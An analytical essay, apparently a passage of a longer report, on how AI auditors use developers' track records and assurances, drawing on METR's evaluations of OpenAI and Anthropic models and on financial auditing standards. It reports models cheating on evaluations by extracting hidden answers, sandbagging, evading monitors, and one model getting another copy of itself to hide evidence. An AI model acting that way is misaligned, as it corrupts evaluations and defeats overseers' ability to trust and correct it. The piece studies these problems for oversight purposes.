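Even rational evaluators look harder at some groups than at others. In *Attention Discrimination*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016) found that employers put less effort into reading applications with minority names, while landlords sought more information about applicants with such names. Their explanation is that employers reject most applicants and look for reasons to accept one, while landlords accept most and look for reasons to refuse. If auditors approve most models, they will similarly tend to examine distrusted developers more closely than trusted ones.

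How much an audit would reveal matters too. *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2022) models employers who interview an applicant only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Applicants from groups whose interviews reveal less are less likely to be interviewed, even if they are equally able. A developer whose models are hard to test could likewise be judged on its record without an audit, and would then have no chance to correct a mistaken prior.

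The second audit in the example was valuable because it was independent. Running the same test again would mostly repeat its blind spots. Kaur warns that when an expert adapts each attack to the model's last answer, a hundred attempts count as one trial, and replication means starting over with a different operator or random seed. For very rare harms, more of the same testing may never be enough, in which case the auditor needs a method that better distinguishes dangerous models from safer ones. If a model misbehaves on fewer than about one prompt in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful output would not halve the odds that it is the more dangerous of Kaur's two models.

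A limited release can also provide evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for deploying self-driving cars in stages, expanding as evidence of safe driving builds up. Staged release suits AI models whose failures are visible and reversible, but it would be reckless for a model that might help someone make a weapon, since one failure during the trial could cause the disaster the auditor wanted to prevent.

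A test also helps only if someone can act on its findings. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a deployment in which evaluation findings arrived every two weeks, but the company updated the live system only three times in five months. Another round of testing might have added little until the company could fix problems faster.

### Probabilities nobody can check

All of this requires a prior, and the most dangerous failures have the least data to base one on. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI rest on neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory. They also argue that a forecaster's track record can't make up for this. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. With a standard scoring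 rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of showing that the other is better.

The objection was aimed at extinction forecasts in public policy, and an auditor who asks whether a model will refuse ordinary harmful requests has much better data. But the objection applies almost as strongly to forecasts of rare catastrophes. At a cost ratio of 1,000, an auditor who never gives a probability below 1 percent would block every model that had passed only one audit of the better kind, and the auditor's past forecasts would not reveal the mistake.

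Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and say that for now these estimates should inform release decisions but not determine them. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), this is already the most common approach. But Koessler and colleagues point out that companies accept some risk whenever they release a model, so they already judge implicitly how much risk is acceptable.

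An auditor can use the binary model to work out what a decision implies about the prior. At a cost ratio of 1,000, approving a model that failed the better audit makes sense only if the prior was below 1 in 8,000. Even without an exact prior, the auditor can ask whether anyone could defend one that low. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, defend the use of probabilities in software safety on similar grounds. If the calculation shows little basis for confidence in a system before anyone has used it, they regard that as a benefit of the method.

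Auditors can also work with a partial prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a technique in which assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, update every prior consistent with those beliefs, and report the worst result. But if assessors state too little, the track record may not affect that result. When Zhao and colleagues' assessor stated only one belief about the company's methods, the worst-case doubt stayed the same no matter how many earlier products had worked perfectly.

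Small probabilities are hard to estimate, which is a stronger objection to excusing a failed audit than to blocking a model that passed. At a cost ratio of 1,000, excusing a fail on the better audit requires confidence that the prior is below 1 in 8,000, while overriding a pass requires only that it be above about 1 in 220. An auditor who can't tell whether the prior is 1 percent or 0.1 percent should still block a model that failed, because both figures are far too high to excuse it. If the model passed, the auditor should test again, because they would block it at a prior of 1 percent but release it at 0.1 percent. A second independent pass would lower even the 1 percent prior to 0.05 percent, so the auditor could release the model without deciding which prior the track record supports.

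## How AI auditors use a developer's word and record

When a developer has too few releases to support a confident prior, an auditor can still ask the developer about the new model. Only the developer can describe most of its training methods, internal incidents and unpublished test results. How useful the answers are depends on trust, meaning how likely the developer is to tell the truth. This is separate from the prior, which is about how safe the model is likely to be.

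### What a reassuring statement is worth

Suppose an honest developer calls its model safe only if it is, and a dishonest developer always does. Let h be the probability that the developer is honest. If the model is safe, the auditor is certain to hear that it is. If the model is unsafe, the auditor hears this only from a dishonest developer, which has a probability of 1 − h. The likelihood ratio in favour of the model being safe is therefore

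1 / (1 − h)

The ratio is 2 if there is a 50 percent chance that the developer is honest, and 20 if the chance is 95 percent. If the developer is certainly dishonest, the ratio is 1, so the statement provides no evidence.

A trusted developer's word can be stronger evidence than an audit. In the earlier example, a safe model was 4.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass the better audit. A reassuring statement is equally strong evidence if the developer has a 78 percent chance of being honest. A 43 percent chance is enough to match the weaker audit.

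A developer with a worse safety record can look safer if it is more likely to be honest. Suppose one developer's new model has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and the developer is 95 percent likely to be honest. Another developer's model has only a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, but the developer is only 50 percent likely to be honest. If both say their models are safe, the probability of danger falls to 1.2 percent for the first model and 2.6 percent for the second.

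A dishonest developer in this model will reassure the auditor as often as asked, so ten reassurances about the same question provide no more evidence than one. Reassurances about different questions also all depend on whether the developer is honest. Suppose an audit's conclusion depends on five assumptions, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is 41 percent. If the developer confirms all five, that chance falls to 26 percent if the auditor initially thought the developer was 50 percent likely to be honest, and to 3 percent if the auditor initially thought 95 percent.

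A developer's admission of a problem is better evidence of honesty than a claim that its AI model is safe. In the theoretical model, only an honest developer admits problems, so one admission proves honesty. A real developer might admit small problems to be believed about large ones, but an admission that harms its interests should still raise the auditor's trust. A claim of safety slightly lowers that trust. If the AI model has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, hearing that it is safe lowers the probability that the developer is honest from 50 percent to 44 percent.

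Honest developers can also be mistaken. If a developer's own tests miss a fifth of unsafe models, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 5, even if the developer is certain to be honest. At 95 percent honesty it is about 4.2, compared with 20 if the tests missed nothing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to expect such mistakes. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to game them. An auditor therefore learns more by asking about things the developer can know for certain, such as how it trained the model, than by asking whether the model is safe.

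### The assurances METR took from OpenAI

For its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions called an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. The assurances covered the model's expected capabilities, the pressures it faced in training, elicitation, and what its tools and permissions let it do.

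Three months later, METR used the checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. METR published a summary of the answers:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training had not made the test results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not suddenly much better at sandbagging or tampering | Its capabilities fitted the trend for the computing power used in training, and there was no particular reason to think its written reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
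| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results, and had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight |
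| METR's forecast for the next six months was reasonable | Confidential information |

METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements" and had assumed they were true.

METR could check some of OpenAI's assurances indirectly. It tried two other harnesses, including OpenAI's own Codex, and both seemed to do worse than its usual one. It also examined 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging. An AI monitor flagged seven of them, but human reviewers judged all seven false alarms. This second check itself depended on one of the assurances, because clean transcripts would have meant little if OpenAI had trained the model to hide its reasoning. No test of the model could have shown what work OpenAI was giving it.

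A false assurance matters only if the truth would have changed the conclusion. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, slightly above GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. Counting cheating as success and leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. METR would be wrong about the danger from the model itself only if OpenAI had concealed a huge improvement.

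The forecast was less secure. METR estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing and projected that they could reach 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 in a bad case. It set an upper bound of 20 hours and judged even that too low for the catastrophes it was considering. An undisclosed technique that raised time horizons by half would have pushed the projection just past 20 hours. OpenAI's assurance covered only techniques known to improve performance "drastically", and a developer could honestly decide that a 50 percent gain didn't qualify.

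In the forecast, the auditor METR explicitly used OpenAI's record in a calculation to predict how capable the company's models would be. The calculation did not include how safe OpenAI's earlier models had been or how truthful the company was.

Eight days after METR's review began, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version being tested and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. This counts in favour of OpenAI's honesty, because METR might never have discovered the problem by itself, and a company interested only in a quick approval could have kept quiet.

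METR has asked Anthropic for similar assurances. At the start of its review of the company's 2025 sabotage risk report, METR sent a checklist of assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on. It could not publish the responses at the time, so readers had to trust METR's judgement of them.

### When the measurement failed

By the time METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its main measurement was no longer usable. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. For example, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer to a task. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

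| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Seven months earlier, counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as success instead of failure had raised that model's estimate by only about 40 percent.

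METR instead relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. METR therefore did not believe the model could fully automate AI research or had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

The benchmark scores were a form of developer assurance. The trend was a track record of the whole field rather than of OpenAI. In the theory's terms, METR judged the model partly by the average of its group, which was recent AI models in general. A developer that had made an unusual breakthrough would be an exception to the trend, and METR had warned in its previous report that it couldn't rule out such a breakthrough.

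OpenAI's own practices partly reassured METR about the alignment of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had tested mainly for capability, but it saw the model cheat, and OpenAI told it about incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour, sometimes by trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR took the fact that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour as a sign that the company would also notice something worse. It also gave OpenAI credit for not training against the model's written reasoning and for monitoring the model's internal use extensively.

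If visible misbehaviour is reassuring, as this argument holds, its absence should be worrying. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An incident log with few entries could mean that the model is safe, that it hides its misbehaviour well or that the company has stopped looking. METR added that a traditional test before release can't determine whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

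OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR believed they were checking for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Testing models without the developer

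METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve were done in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three, all from the first half of 2025, had no company involvement. They covered DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and a later group of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

An outside evaluator can run a model with public weights as often as it likes, modify it and examine its internal workings, which is better access than many partners get. But no one tells the evaluator about a bug, a better harness or how the training worked. The assumptions that OpenAI confirmed for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would remain unconfirmed for a DeepSeek model.

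The same score should therefore leave an auditor less certain about the DeepSeek model. In the example with five assumptions, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one was false, compared with 3 percent after assurances from a trusted developer. This would be true even if DeepSeek was as honest as OpenAI, because a developer's honesty helps an auditor only if the developer answers questions. The lack of an answer is evidence about a developer only if it was asked and refused.

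METR's reports don't show whether it makes this distinction when two models get equal results. The Chinese models were also some months behind the leading American ones, so a mistake about what they could do was less likely to matter.

### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it depends on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine more of the company.

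When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level existing practice had reached. They recommend that audits of frontier AI start at this level, and that the most advanced developers aim to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader assessment of risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out deception by the company serious enough to affect the audit's conclusion.

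In the testimony model, the auditor's conclusion depends less on h at each higher level. At AAL-1, an auditor can reach different conclusions about two developers who supply the same documents, because one is more likely to be truthful. At AAL-4, the developer's honesty should hardly matter. Its safety record could still matter, because the auditor's test may be noisy even when the auditor has ruled out deception.

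A high level therefore doesn't mean that a model is safe or even that the measurement is precise. An auditor with access to all of a company's files might still have no reliable way to predict how a model would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want a finding to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. This would suit developer assurances well. OpenAI's statement that it didn't rely on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety work was about its practice in November 2025. If OpenAI had begun to do so a month later, METR's conclusion about sabotage would have lost part of its basis, even though the model hadn't changed.

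### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving evaluators direct access to some information they previously had to take on trust. Apollo Research had argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic gave the most access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. It compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in large banks.

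OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the November agreements offer less. The terms differ between evaluators:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models and selected alignment evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
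| What the company can remove from reports | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions and other limits affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how refusals and redactions affected its conclusions |

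Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce calls the pilot "not comparable" to employee-level access.

OpenAI intends METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Goodfire, the fourth assessor, will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but says it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

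Apollo Research's embedded evaluation at OpenAI still relies partly on the developer's word. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee describes a problem that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to attest and how this limits its conclusions, so readers will learn that something is missing but not necessarily what. Apollo regards its right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the pilot.

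Employees can also help an auditor judge whether the company's official answers are true. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to OpenAI employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

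An early result from Anthropic shows that giving an auditor deep access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it had the right to redact anything non-public, which covers much more than the categories it had announced in October.

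Readers of that assessment have to trust METR much as METR used to trust developers. That may be an improvement, because METR takes no payment from the companies and has less reason to reassure anyone, though its dependence on them for access is a separate problem. But the evidence was inconclusive even to people who could see it. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also significantly uncertain.

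Redactions sometimes matter less. METR reported that the four companies in its February and March pilot had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

### The European exemption

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sometimes allows an earlier model's record to replace an outside evaluation. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models. They can skip the outside evaluation for a particular kind of severe risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model with respect to that risk.

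The new model has to meet three conditions:

1. The company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, allowing for a negligible margin of error. The company can ignore small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

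Normally, the reference model must also have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, and the company must have judged its risk acceptable. The company must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and under the Code it counts as knowing enough if it developed the model. It must also have no other reasonable grounds for thinking the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

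A separate exception covers companies that search early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. They must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The "similarly safe or safer" exemption depends on the record of one closely related model, not on the company's general reputation, so a famous company with a radically new model would not qualify. This is sensible because a near-copy of a well-tested model should differ from it far less than a developer's releases normally differ from one another.

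But the company decides whether it meets the conditions, so the exemption also relies on its word. The third condition covers only differences that the company knows about. A company that hasn't studied whether a new training method makes its model more deceptive could truthfully say it knows of no such difference. And if the reference model's evaluators missed a flaw that the new model shares, the exemption means no outsider has to look for it again.

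### How well the theory's predictions hold up

The theory predicts that auditors will rely more on the prior when the test is weaker. METR's two OpenAI reports fit this prediction. Both used the same basic method, but the measurement was much less reliable in the second report, and METR no longer used it as its main evidence.

A rough calculation shows how much the weight on the trend should have changed. Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to measure errors on a logarithmic scale. Treating METR's 95 percent intervals as normal on that scale gives an error variance of about 0.15 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about 3.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the cheating attempts discarded. If the trend alone typically predicts a model's time horizon to within a factor of about 1.65, a variance of 0.25, it should get 38 percent of the weight in the first case and 92 percent in the second. The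 normal assumption is poor for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose interval is very lopsided, but METR's decision to set its own number aside roughly matches this result.

This is weak support, because there are only two cases and METR never stated how much weight it gave each source. An evaluator whose test has failed also has little to write about except other evidence, whether or not it is following a theory. And the prior that gained weight was based mainly on the whole field, so the reports don't show that auditors rely more on a particular developer's record when a test is weak.

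The theory also predicts that auditors will read identical results differently for different developers. None of these reports compares identical results from two developers, so none tests this prediction. METR's interpretation of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour comes closest. METR was reassured partly because OpenAI had monitored the model and reported what it found, so the same behaviour in a model from a more secretive company should worry METR more.

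The European exemption is a rule based on a similar distinction. If two companies' new models have identical benchmark scores, but only one company has a safe reference model to compare its new model with, only that company can skip the outside evaluation. This shows that the principle was acceptable enough to include in the Code, but not how auditors form judgements.

According to the theory, deeper access should give an audit more weight, but there is almost no evidence on this yet. The OpenAI pilots have just begun. METR's work at Anthropic shows that access can give auditors important evidence but still leave them uncertain about what it means.

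This third prediction also needs a qualification, because an evaluator inside a company learns about its past models, incidents and habits as well as about the new model. Access therefore reduces both the uncertainty in the record, V, and the audit's error variance, E. The audit gains weight only if E falls by a larger proportion than V. If E fell from 144 to 72 while V fell from 56 to 20, the audit's weight would drop from 28 percent to 22 percent, although the auditor's final estimate would be much more accurate.

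Reliance on the developer's word should fall in either case. Outsiders could measure this by counting the unverified assurances that each report's conclusion depends on, and comparing reports by the same evaluator before and after it got deeper access. Apollo's right to report refused attestations should make part of this count possible for its work at OpenAI.

### An experiment with auditors

A researcher could test the prediction about identical results fairly easily by asking professional evaluators to judge written audit reports on fictional models and randomly varying the developer's history. Each evaluator would read the history, estimate the new model's safety from 0 to 100, then read the audit result and estimate again. The first estimate would show the evaluator's prior, so the researcher could calculate how far the result should move it.

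The histories should vary safety and honesty separately. One developer might have a series of safe models but a habit of hiding incidents, and another several failures, all disclosed. The reports should also vary the audit's precision and whether the evidence came from the auditor's own tests or from the developer. If evaluators follow the theory, a good safety record will raise their estimates for both kinds of evidence, and more so when the audit is noisy. A good honesty record will matter mainly when the evidence comes from the developer.

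Some histories could include an irrelevant detail, such as a founder who is rude to journalists, to check whether taste also affects the estimates.

Suppose evaluators behave as in the earlier example, where developers with identical audit scores got estimates 14.4 points apart after the noisy audit and 7.8 points apart after the precise one. Suppose also that each judgement has a random error of about 15 points, and each evaluator reads 16 reports, four for each combination of safety record and audit precision. A few evaluators would be enough to detect that the developer's record matters. The researcher would need about 41 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that it matters more when the audit is noisy, even if they all reacted to the record in the same way. Recruiting that many might be difficult in such a small profession, though staff at government institutes and academics who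 test models could take part.

Evaluators who guess the purpose of the experiment may try hard to treat every developer alike. To reduce this, the researcher could give each evaluator only one kind of developer, but would then need many more people. An auditing group could also try a simpler version on its own work. It could give a finished set of test results to a second reader without the developer's name, then compare that reader's conclusion with that of the team that knew the name. Experienced readers would recognise some models from their scores or style of reasoning, so the group should also ask the second reader to guess the developer.

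## How auditors and inspectors in other fields use past performance

Researchers have run experiments like this on financial auditors for decades. Accountants, factory inspectors and the regulators of medical devices and aircraft have long had to decide how far to trust a company they know. In most of these fields, inspectors examine less when a company has a good record, but they seldom excuse a defect they find.

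### The audit risk model

A financial auditor looks for material misstatements, which are errors or frauds large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on a company's accounts. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* defines audit risk as the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion when the accounts contain one. It has three parts. Inherent risk is how prone the accounts are to misstatement before anyone checks them. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct a misstatement, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it too. Auditors often multiply the three:

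Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The first two depend on the company and serve as a prior. The auditor controls only the third, and uses the formula to decide how thorough to be.

Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 percent and sets inherent risk at 100 percent, the most cautious assumption. One company's checks catch nine out of ten material misstatements, so its control risk is 10 percent and the auditor's tests can miss half of those that remain. Another company has no reliable checks, so the tests can miss only 5 percent. Both results appear in an illustrative table in *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US regulator, the PCAOB.

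If a material misstatement would affect at least 5 percent of transactions, a random sample of 14 has about an even chance of including an affected one. Raising that chance to 95 percent requires a sample of 59. The first company needs 45 fewer checks because it has good controls.

Auditors don't excuse an error in a sample because the company has a good record. According to the PCAOB's *AU Section 350*, an earlier version of its sampling standard, an auditor who finds more misstatements than the risk assessment implied should change the assessment and consider changing the other tests based on it. The company then loses some of the trust that had shortened its audit.

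The audit risk model is a planning tool and doesn't capture the full effect of the prior. It gives the probability that the accounts contain a misstatement and the auditor misses it. Readers of a clean audit report want the posterior, the probability that accounts which have passed contain a misstatement. If the company's risk of misstatement is 10 percent and detection risk, the chance that the auditor misses a misstatement, is 50 percent, the two figures are close, at 5.0 and 5.3 percent. If the company's risk is 50 percent and detection risk is 10 percent, the model still gives 5 percent, but the posterior is 9.1 percent. A bad record should therefore still count a little after a thorough audit finds nothing.

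For an AI audit, detection risk is the share of unsafe models that pass. The better audit in the earlier release example passes 20 percent of them, so it keeps audit risk at or below 1 percent only if the developer's models have at most a 5 percent chance of being unsafe. If that chance were 20 percent, the audit could pass at most 5 percent of unsafe models to stay within the same limit.

A financial auditor can usually get enough assurance by checking more transactions. The PCAOB's table assumes that sampling is the only important source of error, but AU Section 350 describes others. For example, an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts in a company's books won't discover debts that nobody recorded, however many customers reply. AI tests have far more systematic error of this kind, so a distrusted AI developer may need a different kind of test, not just a longer one.

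### When old evidence expires

Auditors can also reuse some of last year's evidence. The PCAOB's *AS 2110* requires them to consider information from past audits when they assess risk, and *AS 2301* requires them to obtain more persuasive evidence where they judge the risk to be higher.

*ISA 330*, an international auditing standard, limits how long an auditor can rely on earlier tests of a company's controls. Before relying on them, the auditor must consider, among other things, how well the company monitors those controls. If a control has changed in a way that makes the old evidence less relevant, the auditor must test it again in the current audit. According to the text that TaxGuru reproduces, the auditor must test an unchanged control at least once in every third audit, and must test some controls in every audit. The three-year cycle doesn't apply to controls over the most significant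 risks.

This works because a company typically processes thousands of similar transactions under the same controls, and the auditor comes back every year. AI developers can also be audited repeatedly, but their work is much less uniform. Under the accountants' rule, an AI auditor would have to test again from the start after a new training method or a large gain in capability, but could check the developer's security and incident-reporting procedures in rotation because they change more slowly.

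### Past experience of honesty

Under International Standard on Auditing 200, an auditor who has known a company's managers for years and always found them honest "cannot be expected to disregard past experience" of their honesty and integrity. But even an auditor who believes the managers are honest must still be sceptical and can't settle for "less than persuasive audit evidence".

The international auditing standard on fraud used to tell auditors to remain sceptical "notwithstanding" their past experience of management's honesty. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) removed that phrase in *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. IAASB staff explain in *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) that even mentioning past experience might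 unintentionally weaken scepticism. They want auditors to approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes".

The board also deleted a sentence from the fraud standard that let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to doubt them. It considered the sentence redundant because the general standard already states the principle, and worried that the sentence undermined the duty to investigate suspicious documents.

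Under the revised standard, auditors still use the record in other ways. They must compare management's earlier estimates with what happened, such as its estimate of how much of the money owed to the company it would collect. The audit team must also discuss the company's culture and its managers' commitment to integrity. The comparison and the discussion help the auditor decide where fraud is most likely. The auditor must then design tests that don't favour evidence supporting management's claims.

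This is stricter than probability alone would justify, since the word of managers who are probably honest can be strong evidence. But the standard-setters impose the limit because managers who commit fraud can manipulate the records and override the controls, so evidence that depends on their honesty is weakest in the cases the auditor most needs to catch. An AI developer that supplies its own test results and training details is in a similar position to a company's managers. Under the accounting rule, an AI auditor could ask a trusted developer fewer questions about low-risk matters, but could not base an important conclusion on the developer's word alone.

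### What auditors do in experiments

Auditors look harder when they doubt a client. In *Reputation Does Matter*, Beaulieu (2002) gave 63 Canadian audit partners information about a potential client, including whether the local business community respected its chief financial officer. Partners who judged the officer's integrity to be low rated the risks higher, and so recommended collecting more evidence and charging higher fees. A prior should work this way under the audit risk model, although local respect reflects reputation rather than track record.

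Trust can also affect what auditors are willing to accept. Kerler (2005), in *The Effects of Auditors’ Trust in Client Management on Auditors’ Judgments*, gave 89 professional auditors a case in which earlier work with a client had been either satisfying or unsatisfying. The satisfying history produced more trust, and auditors with more trust rated the risk of fraud lower. In a separate study, auditors who trusted management more were more committed to supporting its preferred way of reporting revenue, and more committed auditors found that method more acceptable. The client's financial importance made no difference. Auditors of AI models might therefore become too lenient towards a developer they trust, even with no money at stake.

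The previous year's verdict can have a large effect on inexperienced auditors. Muñoz-Izquierdo, Camacho-Miñano and colleagues (2024), in *Is auditor financial decision-making affected by prior audit report information?*, asked 175 auditors with less than a year's experience to recommend an opinion on an invented manufacturing company. Some saw accounts that showed obvious financial distress, and others saw accounts that were hard to interpret. The researchers also varied the previous year's audit opinion:

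| Previous opinion | Favourable new opinions, ambiguous accounts | Favourable new opinions, poor accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72% | 50% |
| None given | 63% | 36% |
| Clean, with a matter highlighted | 56% | 30% |
| Doubt about the company's survival | 29% | 25% |

A rational auditor would give last year's opinion some weight, because a competent auditor's doubt that a company would survive is still some evidence about the company a year later. Muñoz-Izquierdo and colleagues call the opinion's influence confirmation bias and argue that it should be irrelevant, which is too strong. The experiment shows that the earlier opinion affected auditors' judgments, but it can't show that they gave it too much weight, because nobody worked out how much it deserved.

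The pattern also looks like what the weighting formula predicts. Changing the previous opinion from clean to doubtful cut the share of favourable opinions by 43 percentage points when the accounts were ambiguous and by 25 when they were clearly poor, though the difference between those two effects could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 83 auditors at three levels of experience, the earlier opinion had less influence on more experienced auditors.

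Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright, in *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors' Scrutiny*, separated two effects of a good record that the other studies combine. They asked 63 senior auditors, 90 percent of them from the four largest firms, to review a client's valuation of an investment that had no market price. The value depended on the discount rate, which converts future income into today's money. A lower rate made the investment look more valuable. Management wanted to use 11 percent and cited three comparison companies in support. The most similar company used 14.5 percent, and the least similar used 9 percent.

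In half of the conditions, the client's earlier valuations of other investments had proved accurate, and in the other half they had needed large downward corrections.

| Average judgement | Accurate past estimates | Inaccurate past estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Scrutiny needed (1 to 9, with 5 typical) | 5.33 | 6.57 |
| Reasonableness of the least similar company (1 to 7) | 3.45 | 2.30 |
| Discount rate the auditor would use | 12.38% | 14.03% |

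The standards are meant to produce this extra scrutiny of the client with the worse record. But the auditors also rated the same poor comparison higher when it came from the client with the good record. Some auditors saw a third company that was a weak match, and others saw one that hardly matched at all. Auditors with the distrusted client rated the company that hardly matched lower than the weak match, while those with the trusted client rated the two about the same. The resulting discount rates gave the trusted client an average gain on the investment of $6.7 million, compared with $3.7 million for the distrusted one.

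A panel of ten audit partners had valued the investment without knowing the client's history, and all chose a rate of at least 14 percent. When they then learned the history, none changed their view of the comparison companies, and only one changed the rate, from 15 percent to 16. Their answers are a useful benchmark, but they were asked outright whether the history was relevant, which probably made the right answer easier to see. Moving a little towards the estimate of a client who has usually been right is also not obviously irrational. Rating a bad comparison as a good one is harder to defend, because the similarity between two companies doesn't depend on who suggested comparing them.

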